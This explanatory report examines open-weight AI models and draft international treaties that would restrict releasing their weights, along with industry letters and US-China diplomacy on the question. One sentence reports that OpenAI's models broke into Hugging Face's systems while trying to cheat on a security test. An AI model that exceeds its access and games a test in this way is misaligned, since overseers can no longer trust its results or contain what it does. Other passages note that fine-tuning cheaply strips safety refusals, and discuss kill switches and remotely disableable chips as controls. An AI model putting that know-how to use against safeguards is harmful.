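# Open-source objections to binding international limits on releasing AI model weights

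## What are open weights, and what would an international limit on releasing them be?

Open weights are the trained numbers of an AI model that its developer has put online for anyone to download. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have all released models this way. Several draft treaties and advocacy plans would restrict powerful models in ways that forbid such releases or make them impossible in practice. Open-source developers, researchers, companies and civil-liberties groups object. Much of the argument depends on what a weight file is, what its holder can do with it, and which kind of legal rule each side has in mind.

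### What weights are

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and produces a score for each word or word fragment that might come next. The weights are the multipliers in this calculation. They start random, and training gradually adjusts them until the scores fit real text. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) describe weights as the product of a very resource-intensive training process. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the finished model without repeating that process.

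A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a consumer hard drive, but running it takes specialised hardware. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that other open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device. Among the ten text models that people downloaded most from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, Özcan and colleagues found some that were about 400 times larger than others. A rule that applied equally to all open-weight models would treat a phone assistant the same as a system close to the frontier, meaning the highest capability that exists at the time.

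### What a download allows

Most people use AI through a company's service. The company keeps the weights, runs the model on its own or rented machines, and sends back answers. It can log or filter requests, close accounts, or withdraw the model. Someone who has the weight file doesn't need an account to run the model, and the developer can't see how they use it.

The simplest use of the file is to run the model privately. A hospital can put patient records through it without sending them to another company, and Hedlin notes that businesses and researchers want this kind of control over proprietary data. The holder can also inspect the model by reading the weights and recording the intermediate numbers it computes, whereas a hosted service usually returns little more than text.

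Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, but they decide which data to accept, whereas someone with the weights can use any data they choose. Finally, the holder can redistribute the model, altered or not, and other people can build on the altered version. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes how the developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models have built on a mixture of American and Chinese models to avoid depending on either country.

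Users who can change a model's weights can also change its safeguards, because developers train models to refuse certain requests and that training is stored in the weights. According to Özcan and colleagues, fine-tuning can remove these refusals with minimal cost and effort. They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, sometimes without standard tests detecting it. How much harm this causes is contested.

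### Why nobody can undo a release

Once people have downloaded a weight file, the developer does not know how many copies exist or where they are. The developer can take down the original page. Hosting sites can delete the copies they find, which would at least make the model harder for a casual user to get. Neither step removes copies on private disks, and one remaining copy is enough for the model to spread again.

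Licence terms are a weak substitute for recall. Meta's licences prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted the models anyway. When the developer of a closed service learns of a way around its safeguards (a "jailbreak"), it can change the model or its filters for every user at once. The publisher of an open-weight model can only issue a new version and hope that people switch.

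For many users, this permanence is the attraction. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, contrasts a downloaded file with network equipment from a foreign vendor. The file's owner can copy it, run it on local machines and keep it forever, and no company can switch it off. But Sharma adds that countries that adopt these models come to depend on the next release, which the developer can withhold. Both camps tend to miss this dependence.

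A limit on release has to work before publication, because a regulator who waits for harm cannot recall the weights. Someone must therefore judge the model in advance, from tests of what it can do or from the amount of computation used to train it, and several of the objections to release limits start with that judgment. For the same reason, a treaty could do very little about models already in circulation.

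### Open-weight and open-source

Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source", which is usually wrong. In software, the term means that the code is public and that anyone may use, study, change and share it. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition for software, has also published one for AI. It requires developers to release the weights, the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, all with the same freedoms.

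Many well-known releases are open-weight but not open-source in the strict sense. Özcan and colleagues observe that developers often withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders can modify a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Some licences also restrict commercial use. Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026 under a licence that requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, and Sharma notes that the licence for Meta's Llama models has a restrictive commercial clause.

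A limit on releasing weights would cover both open-weight and open-source AI, since an open-source release includes the weights. Lawmakers could in principle exempt open-source AI and restrict the rest, but that would be an odd safety measure because it would exempt the releases that disclose the most. Publishing code and a description of the data without the weights gives away much less, because anyone who wants the model still has to pay to train it.

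### What a binding international limit would be

A release limit is a legal rule that forbids publishing some models' weights or allows it only on certain conditions, such as passing a safety test or obtaining a licence. The limit is international and binding when states commit to one another by treaty to enforce it, so a government that lets its developers publish a prohibited model violates the treaty. Proposals generally apply the rule only to models above a threshold of training computation or measured capability. Some would block release only indirectly, for instance by stopping the training of powerful models.

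Much of the debate about open weights concerns national bans, which differ from an international limit because each covers only one country's jurisdiction and that country can repeal it alone. Hedlin argues that an American ban would hand the worldwide open-weight market to China. This objection is much weaker against a treaty that China has joined, but almost as strong against one it has not.

Even national measures are often narrower than a ban. Sharma reports that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing and systems, such as an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days. He doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful. These rules limit who may use a model but don't restrict its publication.

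Export controls restrict what may cross a border or reach foreigners. They overlap with release limits because a public download is immediately available to foreigners. A control that covers published weights is therefore close to a ban on publishing them. One that exempts published weights, as the short-lived American rule of January 2025 did, only stops companies from transferring the weights of closed models. According to Sharma, Beijing is reportedly considering controls on the weights of Chinese laboratories' most advanced models. If it adopted them, some of the world's strongest open releases could stop without any treaty, and China could allow them again at any time.

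Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty. Meta has a published safety framework, but Özcan and colleagues found that it released its most advanced open-weight models of 2025 without publishing an assessment against that framework, although the framework did not promise one. They also point out that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Governments make voluntary commitments too, such as the declaration from the February 2025 Paris AI summit, which endorsed open-source AI for the public. It had 64 signatories, but the United States and Britain did not sign.

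### How a treaty reaches a private developer

Treaties bind states, so a treaty normally reaches a company such as Moonshot AI through domestic law. Each member passes or applies a law, and the company answers to its own country's regulators and courts. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each member to make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do what the convention forbids the state to do. The United States ratified it in April 1997, and Congress passed the implementing statute in October 1998. A treaty on weights would probably work the same way, with national laws aimed at developers and perhaps at the sites that host their files. It would not bind developers in countries that never joined. In member countries, the implementing law would still have to comply with the national constitution, which in the United States includes the First Amendment's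 protection of speech.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no treaty limits the release of model weights, and no major power has publicly proposed one.

The most prominent talks are between the United States and China. Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September 2026, produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also lists the dialogue and the channel but uses the term "artificial intelligence". CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to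 set up AI safety channel*, judged that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in the new working groups.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The US government has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. These positions are hard to reconcile with any treaty on weights, at least under the present administration.

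Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the dialogue would involve sharing testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards, he announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained how this would work. Bessent also said that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

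On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain would pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for it: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends and stays "out of the hands of bad actors". That last phrase could be used to argue against open release, but the announcement does not mention open weights or promise a binding text. G20 declarations have no legal force of their own, so a compact in the usual G20 form would be voluntary. The government intends to seek this agreement before it introduces an AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

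China's position matters more here than in most AI diplomacy, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In September 2026 Hedlin listed GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among them. He cited an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. A treaty without China would leave out the main publishers of open-weight models. But Hedlin argues that if Washington proposes a treaty when the United States has no open-weight models strong enough to fall under the rules, Beijing may see it as a pretext for crippling China's AI industry.

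Critics of a binding limit make seven main objections:

- Open release does not add enough danger to justify a ban.
- Limits would entrench the leading AI companies and concentrate power.
- Safety research and open science would suffer.
- Publishing weights is a form of speech that governments may not forbid in advance.
- A treaty would divide the world into AI haves and have-nots.
- Enforcement would require intrusive surveillance of computers and their users.
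- No institution can be trusted to decide which models people may publish.

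## What do the draft agreements say about release?

Two of the most detailed draft treaties on advanced AI contain no article about publishing model weights, but either one would have prevented releases such as DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that a Chinese company put online in January 2025. One bans the transfer of any model trained with too much computation, and the other bans training such models. Other texts are plans and strategies that their backers hope governments will make law. All of these texts come from companies, nonprofits and researchers.

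### An outright ban on publication

The most explicit ban is in a 2024 action plan for the United States by Gladstone AI, a company that the State Department commissioned to study the security risks of advanced AI. The plan would outlaw publishing the weights of advanced models. The United States would legislate first and seek an international regime afterwards.

Until that second step succeeded, the ban would cover only developers under American jurisdiction, so Hedlin's objection that a purely American ban gives the open-weight market to China would apply in full.

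### A ban on transfer and possession

A treaty can prevent the publication of model weights without mentioning it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would require each member state to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a set amount of training computation. The limit would start at 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic in training.

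The treaty does not mention weights, publishing or release. But anyone who puts a model online for download is transferring it to whoever downloads it, so the ban on transfer covers publication on any natural reading. The ban on possession goes further. Many models above the limit are already on private disks, and the treaty makes no exception for models that predate it. Read literally, it would require governments to prohibit people from keeping files they downloaded legally years earlier. Miotti may not have intended this, since the treaty is mainly about development.

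The treaty's regulated band would start at 10^21 FLOP. Developers and users of models in this band would have to show that they follow appropriate safeguards, such as information security requirements and outside audits. Each member would choose which safeguards to require. A country that required developers to keep their weights secure would in effect prohibit publication, while one that required only an audit would not. This could undermine stricter countries' rules, because a model published legally in one country is available in all of them.

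Miotti's draft treaty also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computation they need, and members are expected to lower the limits as training methods improve. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratified it, and other states would join as they ratified. Two small countries with no AI industry could therefore bring it into force without affecting any major developer.

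### A cap on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. Its proposed remedy is a worldwide halt, led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out fifteen articles with these limits:

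- Members would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- They would ban any "post-training" run, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP.
- They would report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, and the developer would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors before starting.
- Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, gives the same figures. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also gives them but describes them as best guesses. The companion draft is more lenient toward developers in the monitored band, because a run may go ahead if the treaty's agency doesn't respond within 30 days. Scher and colleagues require written approval from both countries' inspectors, so either country could block a run by withholding approval.

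None of the articles in Scher and colleagues' draft mentions releasing weights. The word "weights" appears in them only in the definition of training. The draft would not prohibit a developer from publishing a model it had trained within the limits.

This freedom would be of little use to developers of powerful open models. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the cap, and that of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at about 5 × 10^24, five times the cap. Neither company could have trained its model under the agreement, so there would have been no weights to release. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap, and MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 had exceeded 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap.

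The cap applies equally to open and closed models. OpenAI could not train a new model of that size, whether open or closed, but it could keep running its existing models.

Over time the cap would restrict capability less than these comparisons suggest. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If that trend held from R1's release to the end of 2026, a developer could match R1 with roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is half the cap, though the run would still need approval. The drafters restrict research partly to stop this trend.

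#### Models already in circulation

Scher and colleagues defend a cap below the existing frontier by citing an arms control precedent, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The comparison works for training but not for open weights, because nobody can recall downloaded files and destroy them in front of witnesses, as a navy can with its ships.

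The draft agreement's notes acknowledge that governments could not feasibly stop people from using open models released before the agreement, and propose to prevent only large modifications to them. The lower limit on post-training is meant to do this, and it applies to any further training of models that predate the agreement.

That limit would hardly affect ordinary fine-tuning. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each word fragment in the training data. Someone with a 70-billion-weight model could therefore train it on about 24 billion word fragments before reaching even the reporting level of 10^22 operations. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The agreement would leave people free to strip the safeguards from existing open models. That makes sense in a treaty against superintelligence, but it would disappoint anyone who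 mainly fears criminals and terrorists.

The draft also doesn't say whether separate training runs on the same weights count together. This matters little for a closed model, because one company does all the training. But one person can train an open model a little and publish the result, and someone else can continue from there. Each run might stay below the reporting level while the total exceeds it.

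#### New open models and open research

A new model trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could be released openly if the developer obtained approval. The developer would have to hand over its training code, give officials supervised access to its data, and use only training methods from an approved list. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would be exempt from these requirements. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the 10^24 cap. MIRI compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Small open models and much academic work would therefore continue.

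The draft is much stricter about methods, which open developers usually publish along with their weights. It restricts research that would greatly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI, dramatically reduce the computation needed to train it, or make training possible across scattered sites outside monitored facilities. An international body would sort such research into "controlled" and "banned". Members could not assist or share banned research, including by hosting, teaching or publishing it. A paper explaining how to train a strong model with far less computation could be illegal even if it came with no weights.

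Members would refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, and the draft authorises sabotage or military action against superintelligence projects as a last resort. It presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. On paper, a laboratory in a non-member country that trained a model comparable to DeepSeek-R1 could therefore become a target, even if it only wanted to give the model away. But any such action would have to be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out a strike over a model of that size.

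Outside the fifteen articles, Scher and colleagues list steps governments could take immediately. One is to work with China on standards for open model weights and for testing, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This proposal is closer to a rule about release than anything in the agreement.

### Secure custody

Some proposals would let companies keep training powerful models but require them to keep those models secure. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which researchers associated with the Existential Risk Observatory proposed in 2025, sets a threshold of training computation above which development needs close oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes could then pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable, which is why the treaty is called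 "conditional".

An information security audit checks, among other things, whether an outsider could steal the weights. It would be strange to require a company to protect a model's weights from theft and then let it publish them. The effect on open developers would depend on which models the detailed standards covered. If auditors required protection against theft for every model above the threshold, none of those models could be open, but some could if auditors required it only for models that failed a safety test.

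Superintelligence Strategy, published by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in 2025, follows a similar logic. Its nonproliferation section recommends that states keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors by controlling chips, protecting weights and building safeguards into models. Publishing the weights of such a model would defeat this aim, because terrorists could download them too. The strategy's recommendations to governments are not binding. It also accepts that rival great powers will have advanced AI and focuses on denying it to smaller and less predictable actors, whereas MIRI wants everyone to stop.

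### The power to switch a model off

Requiring a shutdown ability creates a similar difficulty. A Narrow Path, published in 2024 by the campaign organisation ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, first through national laws and then through international institutions. It would require licences for models above a certain size, and developers could deploy a model only after making a valid case that it was safe. Companies that rent out computing power would need mechanisms to shut down dangerous activity.

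The developer of a hosted model can at least attempt such a safety case, because it keeps control of the model. The publisher of an open-weight model would have to vouch for every altered version that strangers might make, and a strict regulator would probably refuse to approve the release. A cloud company can stop a model running on its own machines but not one running on a customer's.

Miotti asks states to prepare plans for stopping the spread of a dangerous model, for example by withdrawing access to the developer's online service. This would not stop the spread of a model whose weights have been published. The newsletter writer thezvi raises the problem in *AI #179 Part 2*, while discussing a proposed domestic shutdown rule with fines of around $20 million a day. According to thezvi, open-weight models obviously cannot have a kill switch, and the proposal in effect gives them special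 treatment because they are unsafe in this way.

A shutdown requirement that applies to every powerful model therefore implicitly bans open release. Drafters could exempt models that nobody can shut down, but then a company could escape the rule by publishing its weights.

As a partial solution, Scher and colleagues suggest that monitored data centres might use chips that the agreement's governing council could disable remotely. The council could then stop an open model running in a large facility, whoever had downloaded it, but not one running on a small private cluster. The draft allows up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities, and these have enough memory to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each.

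### Why the drafters want limits

The basic case for these limits is that nobody can recall a published model, and that one actor who ignores the rules can make everyone else's restraint ineffective.

If a regulator wrongly blocks the release of a harmless model, people lose its benefits for a while, but the regulator can correct the mistake the next year. It can't correct the mistake of permitting the release of a dangerous model. It can therefore be right to block a release even if the model is probably safe.

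Better testing would help but would not remove this asymmetry. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits based on what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, so they use computation, which officials can measure, as a substitute. Tests after training can also miss abilities, because someone might later discover a new way of prompting the model that makes it perform much better at a dangerous task. If the model were open, its developer could not withdraw it by then.

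The claim about a single violator comes from a comparison with nuclear weapons. Most accounts credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, with limiting the number of nuclear-armed states. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues argue that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", because they define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If they are right about what such a system would do, a treaty that worked 95% of the time would still fail.

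They also doubt that partial restraint would last. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years.

Open release would shorten both delays. A group that could never afford to train a frontier model from scratch could download one and spend its money on improving it. A country could keep every promise about its own training and still help a violator elsewhere by letting its companies publish model weights. This is the strongest reason for a treaty to cover release as well as training, so it is surprising that MIRI's articles don't address release. The drafters probably left it out because they expect the training cap to prevent anyone from creating a new model whose release would be worrying.

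In response to fears of surveillance, the drafters argue that limiting a few large developers early would protect everyone else's privacy later. Once someone has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones. They can control a closed model by supervising the data centres that host it, but for a published model they might have to supervise everyone with enough hardware to run it. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try.

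This argument depends on acting before such a model exists. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that merely running existing models could substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since then. If current open-weight models can already do useful AI research, leaving existing copies alone is a much larger concession than it was at the time of the draft.

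The case is strong if one accepts its view of the danger. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and few people who believed the risk was that high would object to losing some open models. The case is weaker for fraud, hacking and other harms that societies already live with, because a rule against those can be worth having even if some people break it, and must do more good than harm, like any other rule.

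### The texts compared

| Text | Year | Rule on release | Who it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's compute-cap treaty | 2023 | Bans transfer and possession above 10^24 FLOP; silent on weights and publication | States that ratify it, once two have done so |
| Gladstone AI's action plan | 2024 | Outlaws publishing advanced models' weights | Developers under US law; others only if an international regime follows |
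| ControlAI's A Narrow Path | 2024 | Indirect: licences, safety cases and shutdown mechanisms | Companies under national law, then states under a treaty |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | 2025 | Indirect: security audits and possible pauses above a computation threshold | Member states |
| Superintelligence Strategy | 2025 | Indirect: secure custody of models that could serve as weapons | Nobody; it advises governments |
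| MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues | 2025 | Indirect: bans training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23; no article on releasing weights | Member states, led by the US and China |

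## Who objects, and to what exactly?

People who object to limits on open weights have written a great deal about possible US government action but almost nothing about treaties. They are more varied than the phrase "the open-source community" suggests, and include volunteers who give models away, professors who study them, lawyers who worry about censorship, and some of the world's richest companies.

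| Group | Examples | What a limit could cost them | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source and open-science organisations | Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation | Their purpose and, for Hugging Face, its business | Against a ban, but divided on how developers should release models |
| Academic researchers | Individual professors and laboratories | Models they can open up and alter | Mostly against, though some take the safety worries seriously |
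| Civil-liberties groups | Electronic Frontier Foundation, Center for Democracy and Technology | Freedom to publish | Cautious about any regulation of publishing |
| Start-ups that build on open models | Replit, members of the Little Tech Association | Cheap models that they control | Strongly against |
| Chip and cloud companies | Nvidia, AMD, CoreWeave | Customers | Against; Nvidia's chief executive opposes any slowdown |
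| Sellers of closed models | OpenAI, Google | Little directly, but a ban sets a precedent for government control | Against a ban, but late to say so |

### The measures that prompted the 2026 letter

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price, and promised to publish the weights later that month. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described the reaction in Washington. Officials had considered four measures in 2025, colleagues who disliked regulation had killed all of them, and momentum for a ban was now building again. The four were:

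- adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence;
- a security advisory discouraging companies from using Chinese models;
- an executive order allowing American companies to host these models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- Commerce Department rules against Chinese open models, based on its powers over supply chains.

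Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, had already warned in *6 months to live for open models* (2026) that this threat was more serious than earlier ones because the government had begun to act against closed models. According to Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), the government had effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June over security concerns.

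The night before 24 July, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing American technology through large-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations were options. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote that the administration would almost certainly blacklist some Chinese companies.

The proposals would have restricted use, as the existing federal rules on Chinese models do, and left Moonshot free to publish, although people on both sides called them a ban on open models.

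### What the signatories said

On 24 July 2026 a group of companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft hosts on its website. Accounts differ on whether Microsoft or Nvidia organised it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X.

The signatories argue that AI should develop like the open-source software of the 1980s, which now runs most of the internet. They say that with open weights, a start-up or a university can build on an advanced model without paying to train one, and can use a small, cheap model for a small job. Competition among model developers spreads to chips, cloud services and applications, which lowers prices. Customers keep control of their data and can't be locked into one supplier.

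The signatories make a more ambitious argument about security. They say attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They conclude that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security".

The signatories also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control of a released model and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. The treaty drafters start from the same fact but reach the opposite conclusion. In the letter, the signatories don't estimate how much harm a release could do or say what level of capability would change their minds. That may be normal for an open letter, but these questions are the main point in dispute.

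The letter's signatories say policymakers should widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as an ordinary technique and recommend narrow legal and commercial remedies where someone unlawfully extracts value from a closed model. The White House similarly treated small-scale or authorised distillation as normal and industrial-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts as theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

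About two dozen organisations signed at launch (AI News, *Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, others back open-weight AI*, 2026), and Microsoft listed more than 270 by 3 August. The signatories include Mozilla, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and EleutherAI, a research group that began as a volunteer collective. They also include Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, the military contractor Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI and Google signed days later, after their absence drew news coverage (Masnick, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, 2026). Anthropic did not sign, though it says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

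The letter has fewer independent signatories than the number of signatures suggests, because Microsoft owns GitHub, IBM owns Red Hat, and all four signed. No university or civil-liberties group signed, and neither did Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, the Chinese developers with the most to lose. The letter doesn't mention China.

The campaign seems to have worked. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that the administration dropped the idea of bans for now and turned to making American models more competitive. The White House's August AI framework left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

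### What had changed since 2023

An earlier appeal, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, dates from October 2023, when governments were preparing for the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. It has 1,821 signatures from people who signed as individuals, including Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, Yann LeCun of Meta, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, and government ministers from France and Taiwan.

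The 2023 signatories admitted that people can abuse open models but said the same of proprietary ones, and argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control is the only protection against large-scale harm. They also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power. But they did not reject regulation, and one of their aims was to help regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems. They acknowledged that they disagreed among themselves about how developers should release open-source AI.

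By 2026 that acknowledgement was gone. Supporters now defended openness as good for American leadership and business, and wrote much less about public accountability. Companies that sell chips, cloud services and security software had joined the nonprofits, although the 2023 signatories had already included people from Meta, Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz.

In 2023 the danger of open release was mostly a forecast. By July 2026 the leading open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, and OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a security test. The 2026 signatories used largely the same arguments as in 2023 to defend releasing far more capable systems.

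American companies had also come to depend on Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites figures from a separate report showing that Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% by February 2026. Sequoia has an interest in the subject because it invests in start-ups, but it did not produce the figures. A restriction could now disrupt many American businesses, though few would have noticed it in 2023.

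### How little of this concerns treaties

Neither the 2023 statement nor the 2026 letter mentions a treaty. No open-source organisation appears to have published a direct reply to MIRI's draft agreement or to the other texts that would limit release. The detailed criticism comes from outside these organisations. *Local detours on a narrow path*, for example, which examines how ControlAI's proposed treaty might fail, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers share ControlAI's worries about superintelligence.

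The two camps did answer the same questions when the US Commerce Department asked for comments on open weights in early 2024, though that discussion was about American policy. Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged the government to use "great caution when considering whether and how to regulate the publication of open models". In its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), MIRI stressed that release is irreversible, though it thought the models of the time probably posed no catastrophic risk.

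The silence about treaties is odd, because some drafts would restrict open-source developers more than anything Washington considered in July. Prime Intellect and Nous Research both signed the July letter and work on training models across scattered computers, which MIRI wants to restrict. Article VIII of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft would also cover training methods designed for consumer hardware. Most developers have probably ignored the drafts because no major government supports them, whereas sanctions on Chinese laboratories could have come within weeks.

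The treaty advocates have been nearly as quiet about open weights. Scott Alexander, who writes about AI risk, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral. A few propose policies that would end open weights, but they present this as collateral damage. ControlAI goes further in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, counting open-source releases among the ways AI companies have undermined American national security.

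OpenAI has taken a position in both the debate over open weights and the debate over pacing AI development. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) discusses it alongside the open-weights letter. OpenAI, by then a signatory of the open-weights letter, said it hoped to help build such tools with other laboratories and "the open-source community", according to Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A company can consistently support open release now and the ability to slow down later. But an international limit on training could end large open releases, as MIRI's draft would, and OpenAI's statement does not address that possibility.

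Some of the July arguments are much weaker against a treaty. The warning about driving innovation overseas and Hedlin's warning about China lose most of their force if the other main producers join. The argument about defenders also changes, because an American restriction would take Kimi K3 away from American defenders but leave it with foreign attackers, whereas a treaty would keep future models from both. The arguments about cost and control become stronger, because a start-up could respond to a national ban on Chinese models by switching to an open model from France or the United States, but under a treaty it might have no open model of that strength available.

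### From "never" to "not yet"

The firmest opposition comes from people who oppose slowing AI at all. Huang told a conference in September 2026 to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), which cites the Guardian. He was arguing against slowing development, which MIRI's cap would do, not specifically against a rule on weights. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, called a ban on open models an "existential threat" to hundreds of companies, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

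The July letter's signatories reject prohibition, but the word "premature" implies that some restriction might be timely oneday, and they favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If an open model causes the harm, however, its weights will already have spread by the time the danger is demonstrated. This is less of a problem if closed models reach dangerous abilities first, because an attack using a closed model could demonstrate the danger a few months before an open model could be used for the same attack. A signatory could then accept a limit without contradicting the letter, although a few months is very little time to negotiate a treaty.

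Other writers oppose a ban but expect or accept some limit. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes testing models for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and giving those that pass access to the American market. Uren thinks an outright American ban on foreign open models makes no sense, but he expects frequent releases of powerful open models to end, partly because Beijing will not tolerate them for long. Alexander thinks campaigning for a ban now would waste political capital, because he expects governments to panic and ban open weights after the first serious incident.

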